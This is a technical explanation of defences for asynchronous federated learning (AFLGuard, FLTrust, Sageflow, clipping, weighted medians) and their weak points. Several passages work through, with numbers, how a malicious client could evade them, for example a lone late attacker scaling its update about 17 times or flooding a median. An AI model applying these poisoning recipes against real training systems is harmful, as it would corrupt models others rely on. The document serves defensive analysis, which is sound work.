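$$\lVert g_i-g_s\rVert\le\lambda\lVert g_s\rVert$$

The server applies an accepted update at its original length. The permitted distance shrinks with $g_s$, so the test does not loosen late in training as Zeno++'s does.

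The rule is still lenient about direction. With $\lambda=1.5$, one of the two values Fang and colleagues used, an update can be up to 2.5 times as long as the server's if it points the same way. The limit is about 1.1 times the length of the server's update at right angles to it, and half its length in the opposite direction. An attacker can therefore get reversed updates accepted if they are short enough. At $\lambda=0.5$ the server rejected so many honest updates that the model learned poorly, and at $\lambda=5$ it accepted harmful ones.

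Fang and colleagues tested the method with 20% malicious clients and a trusted set of 100 examples, half of them from a single class. The table gives the share of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images that the final model misclassified.

| Attack | No defence | Zeno++, simplified | AFLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Label flipping | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Random noise | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
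| Gradient multiplied by −10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Backdoor | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Attack designed against AFLGuard | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.36 |

AFLGuard performs best under every attack, though the attack designed against it still raises the error by ten percentage points. Under label flipping, the simplified Zeno++ performs worse than no defence. This version accepts any update with a positive cosine and leaves out $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$, so these figures may understate the original's performance. Gao and colleagues have since retested both methods.

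AFLGuard also needs clean data beyond the 100 examples. Fang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ with a separate set of 200 examples drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. An operator without such a set would have to choose $\lambda$ some other way, and a poor choice can make the defence useless.

### FLTrust

Accepting or rejecting an update discards information about how well it did. FLTrust, an earlier method for synchronous training, uses the agreement as a weight instead. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server compute an update $g_0$ from a trusted set, then give each client a trust score equal to the cosine between its update and $g_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them:

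$$g=\frac{\sum_i \max(0,\cos\theta_i)\,\bar g_i}{\sum_i \max(0,\cos\theta_i)}$$

where $\bar g_i$ is the rescaled update. If three clients have cosines of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, their weights are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Making an update a hundred times as long has no effect on its influence.

With 20% malicious clients and 100 trusted examples, FLTrust's error under untargeted attacks on six datasets was never more than 4 percentage points above that of federated averaging without an attack. One of the attacks was designed against FLTrust. Cao and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed, using MNIST with non-IID clients. The full method had an error of 0.05 to 0.06 with or without an attack.

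- Training on the 100 trusted examples alone gave an error of 0.21.
- Keeping negative cosines raised the error to 0.28 without an attack and to at least 0.90 with one.
- Leaving updates at their original length made little difference under most attacks, but boosted backdoor updates raised the error to 0.94.
- Shortening long updates without lengthening short ones gave 0.06, almost the same as the full method.
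- Including the server's own update in the average with a trust score of 1 raised the error to 0.94 under the adaptive attack.

The fourth result suggests that a plain size limit provides most of the benefit of rescaling. The last is a reason not to give the trusted set too much direct influence on the model.

FLTrust needs several updates to compare because it divides each update's weight by the total. If an asynchronous server applied the formula to one update at a time, the weight would cancel, and an update with a cosine of 0.01 would count as much as one with 0.99. The result would be the simplified Zeno++ that Fang and colleagues tested. The server can restore the weighting by buffering several updates, or by using the cosine or the measured loss to scale each step without dividing by the total.

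Even with a buffer, dividing by the total can favour an attacker. When clients' data differ widely, honest updates may agree only weakly with the server's. Suppose nine honest updates each have a cosine of 0.1 with the server's update. A malicious client that can estimate the server's direction, for instance by training on its own clean data, could send an update with a cosine of 0.6. That update would get 40% of the weight, compared with 10% in a plain average. If its length is 1, it has a component of length 0.8 at right angles to the server's update, and the attacker can choose any perpendicular direction for that component.

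### What the trusted set has to contain

In these experiments, a trusted set of 100 examples, or ten images per class, seems to be enough for both FLTrust and AFLGuard on MNIST. Adding more examples to FLTrust's set helped only slightly. MNIST is a simple task, so it is hard to infer from these results how many examples a harder task would need.

The mathematical guarantees help little in choosing how many trusted examples to use. Both methods' error bounds include a term that grows with $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of model parameters and $n$ the number of trusted examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 100. The proofs also assume strong convexity, meaning that the loss has a single, well-defined low point, which is generally not true of neural networks.

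The mix of examples in the trusted set matters more than their number. Fang et al. and Cao et al. both skewed it by drawing a growing share of the examples from one class. The table shows error rates on MNIST with non-IID clients, first without an attack and then under an adaptive attack.

| Share from one class | Zeno++, simplified | AFLGuard | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (balanced) | 0.05, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.05, 0.06 |
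| 0.6 | 0.10, 0.12 | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.08, 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.55, 0.88 | 0.06, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.11, 0.12 | 0.80, 0.90 |

The FLTrust figures come from synchronous training with a different adaptive attack, so small differences between columns mean little. The clearest result is that the simplified Zeno++ collapses even without an attack. A server whose trusted data contains only one digit computes a gradient unrelated to most of what the clients are learning, and it rejects honest updates that happen to point slightly in the opposite direction.

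FLTrust's failure would be harder to notice. At a share of 0.8, its error is 0.11 without an attack, which an operator might accept, but 0.90 under attack. On Fashion-MNIST at a share of 0.6, an attack raises the error from 0.15 to 0.90. An operator therefore can't confirm that the trusted set is good enough from a trial run with only honest clients.

AFLGuard remains robust even when every trusted example shows the same digit, probably because its loose limit on direction lets through honest updates at right angles to the server's. In that case, the trusted set does little more than indicate how long an update should be.

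Clients with rare data suffer most when the trusted set does not cover that data. If only slow clients hold four of the ten classes and the trusted set lacks those classes, their scores will not reflect how much their updates help the model recognise them. Their scores may even fall if learning the new classes temporarily raises the error on the old ones. A designer should therefore check acceptance rates separately for each group of clients.

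Suitable data can be hard to collect, because organisations often choose federated learning when the server can't get data like the clients'. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which could ask employees to type on its keyboard app, but one company's employees don't write like the whole population. Xie and colleagues suggest a trusted third party, or trusted clients who upload some of their data with noise added for privacy. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) counts separate validation data among the strong assumptions behind many robust rules, and *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) proposes a defence that doesn't need it.

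A poisoned trusted set could be worse than none, since every client's score depends on it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail in this case, as do Cao and colleagues. A few bad examples may be enough to cause this. Late in training the model fits clean examples well, so their gradients are short, while mislabelled examples still produce long ones. Suppose 10 of 100 trusted examples are poisoned, with gradients ten times as long as the rest. If the gradients within each group point in the same direction, the poisoned group contributes 100 units to the sum and the clean group 90. The server would then favour clients whose updates fit the poisoned examples. The open internet is therefore a poor source of trusted data, and someone other than the people who assemble the set should also check it.

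### Why a backdoor can score well

All these methods judge an update by its effect on clean data. The server doesn't know a backdoor's trigger, so the trusted set won't contain it. An attacker can train on both clean and triggered data, producing an update that improves the model on clean inputs while planting the backdoor.

Suppose the server's update and an honest update both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.5. A malicious client sends the honest update plus a backdoor component of length 1 at right angles to both. The cosine with the server's update falls to $0.5/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.35. Zeno++ accepts the malicious update at every bound in the earlier table. AFLGuard with $\lambda=1.5$ also accepts it, since its distance from the server's update is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. FLTrust gives it about 71% of the weight it gives the honest update.

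A backdoored model can even be more accurate on normal images than a clean one. When Cao and colleagues attacked undefended federated averaging on non-IID MNIST, the backdoor worked on every triggered image, yet the error on normal images fell from 0.04 to 0.02, so a server that compared the two models on clean data would have chosen the poisoned one. They suspect that the attacker's modified copies of training images made the data more varied and so helped the model generalise.

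Despite this, the backdoor attacks in these experiments mostly failed, with success rates of at most 3% against FLTrust and 4% against AFLGuard. But the attackers multiplied their updates by a large factor, as model replacement requires, and both defences limit the length of updates. The results are therefore good evidence that a length limit stops boosted backdoors, but much weaker evidence that a trusted set can detect a backdoor whose updates have a normal length.

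*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that filtering and trust-based defences rely on attackers producing detectable anomalies in direction, similarity or behaviour over time. An attacker who knows this can avoid producing them. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that optimise each poisoned update to pass common defences, some by keeping the changes small. Several clients could then plant a backdoor over many rounds, using updates that each improve the model on the trusted set.

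## Combining age and performance in one rule

Discounting updates by age gives full weight to an attacker who submits promptly, and testing them on trusted data can penalise an honest update just because it started from an old model. *Sageflow* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021) uses both age and performance, but at separate stages. The server first compares the performance of updates that started from the same version of the global model, then discounts each group according to the age of that version.

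### How a round works

Sageflow is a form of buffered training that runs on a clock: the server merges at fixed intervals, however many results have arrived, and late results go into a later merge. Clients return complete models. At each merge the server takes five steps:

1. It groups the models that have arrived by the version they started from, so all models in a group have the same staleness.
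2. It runs each model on a trusted set, which Park and colleagues call public data, and measures the average loss and the average entropy (a measure of how uncertain the predictions are). It discards any model whose entropy exceeds a threshold.
3. It averages the remaining models in each group, giving client $k$ the weight

$$\beta_k=\frac{n_k/\ell_k^{\,\delta}}{\sum_j n_j/\ell_j^{\,\delta}}$$

where $n_k$ is the client's number of training examples, $\ell_k$ is its loss, and the sum covers the remaining clients in that group.

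4. It gives each group $g$ a weight $\omega_g$ proportional to $N_g/(\tau_g+1)^{\lambda}$, where $N_g$ is the group's total number of examples and $\tau_g$ its staleness. These weights sum to 1.
5. It moves the global model part of the way towards the result, where $v_g$ is the average for group $g$:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,w_t+\gamma\sum_g \omega_g v_g$$

Park and colleagues count staleness from 1, so their formula has no "+1". Setting $\delta=0$ turns step 3 into federated averaging, and setting $\lambda=0$ removes the age discount. As in federated averaging, the server has to trust the $n_k$ that each client reports.

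The server needs only predictions, not gradients, to measure loss and entropy. With 20 arriving models and 1,000 trusted images, it makes 20,000 predictions per merge. It also has to see each model individually, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Park and colleagues leave combining the two methods to future work.

### Why the server measures both entropy and loss

For a single input, the entropy of a model's prediction is $-\sum_q p_q\ln p_q$, where $p_q$ is the probability the model gives to class $q$. With ten classes, the entropy is 2.30 if the model gives every class a probability of 0.1, and 0.54 if it gives one class 0.9 and splits the rest evenly. Unlike loss, entropy doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a model can be confidently wrong and still have low entropy.

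In the main model-poisoning attack that Park and colleagues tested, a malicious client multiplies its model by −0.1. Ignoring bias terms, this shrinks the outputs of a three-layer network roughly a thousandfold, so the predictions spread almost evenly over the classes. Their entropy is then close to its maximum, but the loss may look normal compared with that of honest clients with non-IID data.

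Suppose an honest client has data from only two of ten classes. Its model is almost perfect on those two, but gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 on images from the other eight. Its loss on a balanced trusted set is about 5.5. The poisoned model, which spreads probability evenly across all ten classes, has a loss of 2.3. At $\delta=1$, loss weighting would give the poisoned model 2.4 times the weight of the honest one. Entropy distinguishes the two models because the honest client's model is confident even when it is wrong.

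A client that trains on flipped labels produces a model with confident predictions, so its entropy resembles an honest client's, but its loss on correctly labelled data is high. Boosted backdoor updates also tend to have a high loss. On Fashion-MNIST, Park and colleagues found that using only entropy or only loss made accuracy much worse than using both.

The filter worked well with thresholds between 1 and 2. A threshold of 0.3 discarded many honest clients, while 2.5 could discard nothing, because entropy over ten classes never exceeds 2.30. For a task with 100 classes, the maximum is 4.61, so an operator would need to choose a new threshold.

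### One round in numbers

Suppose the global model is at version 7 and one of its parameters is 3.0. Six clients with equal amounts of data return models. Client C has flipped its labels, and client D sends −0.1 times the global model. The entropy threshold is 1.

| Client | Starting version | Value returned | Entropy | Loss | Weight in group, δ = 1 | Weight in group, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
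| A | 7 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.485 |
| B | 7 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.485 |
| C | 7 | −2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.111 | 0.030 |
| D | 7 | −0.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | discarded | discarded |
| E | 6 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F | 6 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At $\delta=1$, the inverse losses of A, B and C are 2, 2 and 0.5, and dividing each by their sum, 4.5, gives the weights in the table. Their group average is 2.62, compared with about 1.03 for a plain average of A, B, C and D. Squaring the losses raises the group average to 3.04. The average for E and F is 2.6 in both cases.

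With $\lambda=1$, the group from version 7 counts as four clients at full weight and the group from version 6 as two at half weight, so they get 80% and 20% of the merge. With $\gamma=0.5$, the new value of the parameter is

$$0.5\times3.0+0.5\times(0.8\times2.62+0.2\times2.6)=2.81$$

At $\delta=2$ it is 2.98.

The first group counts as four clients, even though the server discarded D, because the published formula computes $N_g$ before filtering. An attacker could exploit this by making three clients send high-entropy models that the filter will discard, so that a fourth gets the weight of all four. If the filter discards a whole group, the formula gives weight to an empty average, which amounts to a model of zeros. The server should compute group sizes after filtering and skip empty groups.

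### A client alone in its group

Sageflow compares losses within a group because a model that started from an older version will usually have a higher loss even if its client is honest. Comparing it with newer models would penalise its age twice, once through the loss and again through $\lambda$.

However, a client that is alone in its group gets a loss weight of 1, whatever its loss. This follows from the formulas in *Sageflow*, although the paper does not examine this case.

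Suppose eight honest clients arrive on time and one attacker arrives one version late (staleness 2 in the count that Park and colleagues use). All nine have equal amounts of data. With $\lambda=1$, the honest group has a total weight of 8 and the attacker has 0.5, so the attacker contributes $0.5/8.5$, or 5.9%, of the merge. If the attacker had arrived on time with a loss of 10, against 0.5 for each honest client, its share would have been 0.6% at $\delta=1$ and almost zero at $\delta=5$.

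The attacker can cancel the 5.9% by scaling its update about 17 times. If the honest clients return 3.0 for a parameter and the attacker wants 8.0, it sends $3+17\times5=88$. The merged value is then

$$\frac{8\times3+0.5\times88}{8.5}=8$$

If $\gamma=0.5$ and the global value is also 3.0, the attacker has to scale by 34. Scaling will probably give the model a very high loss, but the loss no longer affects the attacker's weight. The entropy filter may not help either, because larger outputs tend to make predictions more confident. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.5 cuts the attacker's share to 4.2%, so the attacker has to scale by about 24 instead of 17.

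As in FedAsync, clients report the version they started from, so an attacker can get a group to itself by reporting an old version that no other client is using. The server's own record of versions prevents this, but a client can still delay its result until no others from the same version are likely to arrive.

This case must have been rare in the original experiments, where delays were random. In the backdoor tests with late clients, the server chose ten clients per round, one of them malicious, and each arrived 0, 1 or 2 rounds late with equal probability. The chance that all nine honest clients had a different delay from the attacker is $(2/3)^9$, or 2.6%. The tests therefore provide little evidence about an attacker that deliberately arrives alone.

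Limiting the length of updates would address the problem most directly. The server can subtract the starting version from each returned model and shorten the difference if it is too long, but it has to store recent versions. If the limit is twice the length of a typical honest update, the lone attacker in the example can move the merged model by at most $0.059\times2$, or about 12% of an honest update's length, per round, though it can repeat the attack in later rounds.

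The server could also normalise once over all arriving clients, using a weight proportional to $n_k/(\ell_k^{\delta}(\tau_k+1)^{\lambda})$. In the example, the attacker's share falls to 0.3% at $\delta=1$. But this brings back the double penalty for honest late clients, which would be harshest on a slow client with rare data. Pooling very small groups with the next-newest group would be a compromise. Park and colleagues tested none of these changes.

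### The convergence bound

Park and colleagues prove a limit on how far the global model's expected loss can be from the lowest possible loss after a given number of rounds. The limit has two parts. One is the initial gap, which shrinks by a constant factor each round. The other is an error that remains however long training continues, and it has three sources:

- The first is variation in clients' gradients, including the differences caused by non-IID data.
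- The straggler term measures how much worse older versions of the global model were than the current one, weighted by the influence of the groups that started from them. Raising $\lambda$ reduces it.
- The attacker term measures how bad the malicious models are, weighted by the influence they keep within their groups. The entropy threshold and $\delta$ control it.

This separation lets a designer adjust the treatment of late clients without changing the treatment of malicious ones. However, a very large $\lambda$ effectively ignores late clients, and a very large $\delta$ leaves only the client with the lowest loss in each group.

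Like the proofs for FLTrust and AFLGuard, this proof assumes strong convexity, so it does not cover the neural networks in the experiments. Its bound also uses the largest value of the attacker term over all groups and rounds. Park and colleagues argue that this term falls to zero as $\delta$ grows, but they assume that each malicious client shares a group with an honest client that has a much lower loss. If an attacker is alone in its group, their argument fails. The bound still holds, but one heavily scaled model can make the attacker term so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing.

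### The original experiments

The main experiments used a trusted set containing 2% of the training data and 100 clients, each with images from two classes. For model poisoning and label flipping, the server chose 20 clients per round, 20% of them malicious. For backdoor attacks, it chose 10 clients per round, 10% of them malicious, and the data split was less extreme. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with late clients. The first two results columns show accuracy, where higher is better, and the last shows the attack success rate, where lower is better.

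| Method | Accuracy, model poisoning | Accuracy, label flipping | Success rate, boosted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median, wait for all clients | 17.17% | 58.51% | 81.74% |
| Geometric median, wait for half | 10.00% | 62.13% | 82.26% |
| Geometric median, ignore late clients | 10.00% | 64.51% | model did not train |
| Geometric median within age groups | 10.00% | 64.18% | 90.79% |
| Sageflow's filter and weights with FedAsync | 53.03% | 51.28% | 91.34% |
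| Sageflow | 63.76% | 64.87% | 5.56% |

The geometric median reached only 17.17% under model poisoning with late clients. In a separate test without late clients, it reached 16.43% and Sageflow 65.47%, so waiting for late clients does not explain the geometric median's low result. The geometric median needs honest clients to hold most of the weight, and dividing arrivals into small age groups makes it more likely that attackers dominate one of them. Sageflow's filter does not need an honest majority, but combining it with FedAsync did worse because updates arrived one at a time.

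Sageflow's advantage varied with the task and the attack. The large gains came on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, under model poisoning and boosted backdoor attacks. Under label flipping on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was less than a percentage point higher than that of the geometric median that ignored late clients. On MNIST, the geometric median that waited for all clients reached 96.20% accuracy under model poisoning, compared with Sageflow's 97.27%, and already held the backdoor's success rate to 3.17%, compared with Sageflow's 0.21%.

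Park and colleagues also tested Sageflow on Fashion-MNIST without late clients, where it withstood label flipping by up to 40% of clients but deteriorated at 50%. When malicious clients scaled their models by 10 instead of 0.1, it performed well even with 60% of clients malicious. It still outperformed the alternatives when delays ranged from zero to eight rounds.

In a small medical test, ten clients held chest X-rays from three classes, and the server held only 15 images. Sageflow was the only method that withstood both label flipping and model poisoning, but the test set had only 66 images, so each image accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

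For model poisoning and label flipping in the tests without late clients, $\delta$ and the entropy threshold were both 1. For backdoors, $\delta$ was 5 and the threshold was 2. If an honest client's unusual data double its loss compared with others in its group, it gets half their weight at $\delta=1$ but only a thirty-second at $\delta=5$. The backdoor setting therefore penalizes honest clients with rare data much more, and an operator has to choose one setting without knowing which attack will come. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) proposes learning the weights together with the model instead of fixing them by formula.

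### Where the trusted data came from

The server's public data were a random 2% of the training set that also supplied the clients, or 1,200 images for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Their mix of classes was about the same as in the clients' combined data. Gao and colleagues say that assuming such a close match is often unrealistic.

A much smaller trusted set, with 1% of the training data, still worked on Fashion-MNIST, but reducing it to 0.03%, or 18 images, weakened the defence. In these tests, the clients supplied the trusted images, which would be unsafe if malicious clients could contribute.

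Park and colleagues compared Sageflow with FLTrust, applied within the same age groups, under model poisoning with late clients. On Fashion-MNIST, both reached about 86.5% accuracy when the trusted data had a balanced mix of classes. When the mix was uneven, Sageflow reached 85.6% and FLTrust 81.5%. A server that knew which clients were honest and averaged only their updates reached 86.9%.

*Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) tested a larger mismatch, using photographed house numbers (SVHN) as trusted data for two sets of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. All clients sent their updates on time. Under one form of label flipping, Sageflow still reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST. Another attack, Min-Sum, keeps malicious updates about as close to the honest ones as the honest ones are to each other. With 40% of clients malicious, Min-Sum cut Sageflow's accuracy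 on USPS to 14.09% in one of two data splits and 50.59% in the other. A trimmed mean-or-median method that used no trusted data stayed above 95% in both.

These results do not show how much of the failure came from the mismatched data, because the benchmark did not include the same test with matching data. The entropy threshold may also have contributed. It was set at 2.2, just below the maximum of 2.30, so the filter could discard only models that were close to guessing at random.

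### Backdoors without boosting

Park and colleagues also tested a backdoor in which malicious clients returned their models without scaling them up. Sageflow slowed the backdoor's spread more than the other methods did but did not stop it. The backdoored models had loss and entropy much like honest ones on clean images, so the server had little reason to reduce their weight.

If ten clients arrive together with equal amounts of data and equal losses, a malicious one gets 10% of the weight in the merge at any value of $\delta$. The 5.56% success rate on CIFAR-10 therefore applies only to the boosted attack. In the 2023 benchmark, one backdoor attack against Sageflow succeeded on 98.70% of MNIST images containing the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images was 99.17%.

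## Using weights inside a median or trimmed mean

The lone attacker in the Sageflow example had 5.9% of the weight in the average, but it could still set the result by multiplying its update by about 17. With a smaller weight, it would have needed a larger multiplier. Blanchard and colleagues note that a weight of zero would stop an attacker, but the server would have to know which client to exclude. A server that doesn't know can limit the length of every update, or keep the weights and replace the average with a robust rule.

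### Capping the length of an update

A cap $C$ shortens any update that is too long and leaves its direction alone:

$$\hat g=g\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

With $C=2$, an update of length 40 shrinks to length 2. A client with 5% of the weight can then contribute at most 0.1 to the average.

In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), clients cap their own updates and the server then takes a trimmed mean. A malicious client can skip the cap, so the server should apply it again. The cap matters most when there are more attackers than the trimming allows for. Suppose the server expects one attacker and drops the highest and lowest of ten values, but two attackers each send 1,000. One of these values remains after trimming and gets an eighth of the weight in the average, which adds 125 to the result without a cap and 0.25 with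 a cap of 2.

Honest updates shrink during training, so a fixed cap becomes too loose. One remedy is to set the cap to the median length of the current updates. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) objects that a malicious update cut to the median length is still longer than many honest ones, so it cuts every update above the median to the length of the shortest. If four honest updates have lengths 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 and a malicious one has length 40, this rule cuts both the malicious update and the honest one of length 1.5 to 0.5. An attacker with a second client could also send an update of almost zero length, which would shrink every update above the median to almost nothing.

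The server can also measure length from a centre other than zero. If honest clients all send values near 5, a cap of 6 around zero admits −6, while a cap of 1 around 5 admits only values from 4 to 6. This is centered clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, combined with momentum on the clients. With centre $a$ and radius $R$, the merged update is

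$$a+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{clip}_R(x_i-a)$$

and no client can move it by more than $R/n$. If the centre comes from the previous round, the server can process each update on arrival, which a median does not allow. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, prove that some outside information of this kind is necessary: no robust rule can treat each update separately and average the results without it.

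All these caps apply to one update. A client that sends ten capped updates while others send one still has ten times their influence.

### Counting updates instead of clients

A median is safe while attackers supply fewer than half of the updates, but in asynchronous training a fast client sends more updates than a slow one. Suppose two of ten clients are malicious and each sends five updates for every one from an honest client. They then supply 10 of every 18 updates, or 56%, and can move the median to any value they choose.

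If a fraction $p$ of clients is malicious and each sends $r$ updates for every honest client's one, the attacker's share of updates is

$$\frac{pr}{pr+1-p}$$

If a fraction $p$ of clients is malicious and each sends $r$ updates for every one an honest client sends, the malicious share of updates reaches one half at $r=(1-p)/p$. That is four updates per malicious client when 20% of clients are malicious, and nine when 10% are. A client that skips the training can easily send updates at either rate. Otsuka and colleagues call this a flooding attack.

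Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, therefore state their assumption in terms of updates, requiring that malicious clients send less than half of them. Their server stores the latest vector from each client and a count of the updates that client has sent. Whenever a new vector arrives, the server aggregates all the stored vectors, weighting each by its client's count. The server can thus compare the new vector with those from other clients without waiting for more to arrive.

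### What makes a weighted rule robust

Suppose the server holds vectors $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with positive weights $s_1,\dots,s_m$, and malicious clients hold at most a share $\lambda$ of the total weight, with $\lambda<1/2$. Let $\bar x$ be the weighted average of the honest vectors alone, and let $\rho^2$ bound their weighted average squared distance from it. Dahan and Levy call a rule weighted robust if its output $\hat x$ satisfies

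$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat x-\bar x\rVert^2\le c_\lambda\,\rho^2$$

The factor $c_\lambda$ relates the error to the spread of honest vectors and does not depend on how large the malicious ones are.

The weighted median meets this definition. The server sorts the clients' values for one parameter, adds up their weights starting from the smallest value, and takes the first value at which the running total exceeds half the total weight. If the running total lands exactly on half, the server averages that value and the next. Suppose one honest client sends 1.0 with weight 5, another sends 1.2 with weight 3, and a malicious client sends −9.

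| Malicious weight | Attacker's share | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 47% | −3.6 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 50% | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| 9 | 53% | −4.3 | −9 |

At weight 7, a malicious value of −9,000 would still leave the median at 1.0. At weight 9, the attacker chooses the result exactly.

The weighted geometric median, which Pillutla and colleagues approximate, also qualifies. Here the weights are update counts. For a single parameter, it equals the weighted median.

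The definition accepts any positive weights, and Dahan and Levy suggest batch size as another candidate. An age discount would also fit, but it makes the rule easier to break. In a buffer of ten where honest updates have staleness 8 and malicious ones are fresh, FedBuff's discount gives each honest update a third of a malicious one's weight. Three malicious updates then outweigh seven honest ones by 3 to 2.33, so three attackers can control a median that would withstand four without the discount. A weight based on a client's own claim, such as its number of training examples, is worse because one client could claim more than half of the total weight.

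### Trimming around a robust centre

For both medians, Dahan and Levy prove

$$c_\lambda=\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{1-2\lambda}\right)^2$$

The median's error factor is 1.27 when the attacker's share is 0.1 and 9 when it is 0.4, and it grows without limit as the share approaches one half. A median discards useful information from honest clients even when nobody is attacking, so the factor is still 1 at a share of zero, whereas a plain weighted average would have no error.

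Their remedy is to use the median only as a guide to which vectors to average:

1. The server computes a weighted median or geometric median as a centre.
2. It sorts the clients' vectors by distance from that centre.
3. It keeps the nearest ones until they hold a share $1-\lambda$ of the total weight, counting only part of the last vector's weight if necessary.
4. It takes the weighted average of what it kept.

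In the example with malicious weight 7, the total is 15 and the centre is 1.0. If the server keeps a weight of 8, it averages only the two honest values and gets the honest average of 1.075. Choosing that weight requires a good estimate of the attacker's share. An operator who assumed 0.4 instead of 0.47 would keep a weight of 9, including one unit of −9, and the result would fall to −0.04. When trimming, the operator should therefore overestimate the share rather than underestimate it. The median needs no such estimate.

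Dahan and Levy prove an error factor of $60\lambda(1+c_\lambda)$ after trimming. Leaving out constants, they summarise the benefit as multiplying the error factor by $\lambda$, so that the error vanishes when there are no attackers.

| Attacker's share | Proven factor, median alone | Proven factor, after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 13.6 |
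| 0.4 | 9 | 240 |

The guarantee improves only when the attacker's share is below about 0.8%. These are upper bounds, so trimming may do much better in practice, but experiments would have to show that it helps at realistic shares.

### Why frequent clients get more weight

Weighting by count makes sense if a client's vector becomes more accurate with each update. A plain gradient does not, since the hundredth one is as noisy as the first. Dahan and Levy's clients send a form of momentum instead, a running estimate that carries information forward from earlier gradients. Ordinary momentum has the drawback that old gradients belong to old versions of the model, so each client corrects for the model's movement:

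$$d=g+(1-\beta)\,(d_{\text{old}}-\tilde g)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient on fresh examples at the newest model, $\tilde g$ is the gradient on the same examples at the model the client received before, and $d_{\text{old}}$ is the client's previous estimate. Suppose the previous estimate was 2.0 and the fresh examples give 2.6 at the old model and 1.9 at the new one. The gradient on these examples seems to be about 0.6 too high. With $\beta=0.1$, the client subtracts 90% of that excess from 1.9 and sends 1.36. The correction requires a second gradient computation for every update.

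Setting $\beta=1/s_i$, where $s_i$ is the client's update count, makes the estimate use the client's whole history. Its expected squared error is then at most $\tilde\sigma^2/s_i$, where $\tilde\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the gradients and the variation in delays. Suppose two honest clients have sent 90 and 10 updates, and their errors are independent and equal to this bound in expected square. Weighting their estimates by update count gives an expected squared error of $\tilde\sigma^2/100$, the same as if a single client had sent all 100 updates. Weighting them equally gives $\tilde\sigma^2/36$.

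The method also reduces the effect of staleness without discounting stale updates. Clients compute gradients at a weighted average of all the server's past models, and this average moves more slowly as training proceeds. If $D$ is the diameter of the set of allowed models, the average moves at most $4D\tau/t$ during the $\tau$ updates before update $t$. For a delay of 20 updates, this bound is 8% of $D$ at update 1,000 and 0.8% at update 10,000.

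### The convergence result and its assumptions

With this momentum and any weighted robust rule, Dahan and Levy prove that the expected gap between the final loss and the lowest possible loss after $T$ updates is at most of the order of

$$\frac{D}{T}\left(G^*+\ell\mu D\sqrt{1+c_\lambda}\right)+D\tilde\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+m\,c_\lambda}{T}}$$

where $m$ is the number of clients, $\mu$ is the average over time of the longest delay, $\ell$ limits how sharply the loss curves, and $G^*$ is the length of the gradient at the best model. The gap goes to zero as training continues, even with attackers present. Dahan and Levy say that no earlier asynchronous defence had such a guarantee, including Zeno++ and AFLGuard, which use trusted data. Four times as many updates roughly halve the gap once the second term dominates. Attackers still slow training: with 17 clients and $c_\lambda=1$, the second term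 needs 18 times as many updates to reach the same level as with $c_\lambda=0$.

The proof assumes that the loss is convex and that all honest clients draw their data from one distribution, so it doesn't cover ordinary neural networks or non-IID data. A client's longest delay can be at most a fixed multiple of its shortest, so a phone that disappears for a week would weaken the bound considerably. The attacker's share must also stay below one half throughout training, not just on average. With $\lambda=0.4$, for example, the first malicious update can't arrive before the third update overall.

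Storage is a more practical limit. The server has to keep one vector per client, which takes about 4 gigabytes for 1,000 clients and a million-parameter model at four bytes per parameter. That is manageable for a group of hospitals but probably not for millions of phones.

### What Dahan and Levy tested

The main experiments compared weighted and unweighted medians with 17 clients, 8 of them malicious, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Within each group, a client's chance of sending the next update was proportional to the square of its number, so a few clients sent most of the updates. On CIFAR-10, malicious clients sent 30% of the updates in the label-flipping test and 40% in the sign-flipping test. Weighting consistently improved accuracy for both the coordinate-wise and the geometric median.

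The set-up favours weighting because the malicious clients are slower than the honest ones and send fewer updates. They make up 8 of the 17 clients, or 47%, and at that share the error factor for an unweighted median is 81. They send only 30% or 40% of the updates, so weighting by update count lowers the factor to 3.1 or 9, respectively.

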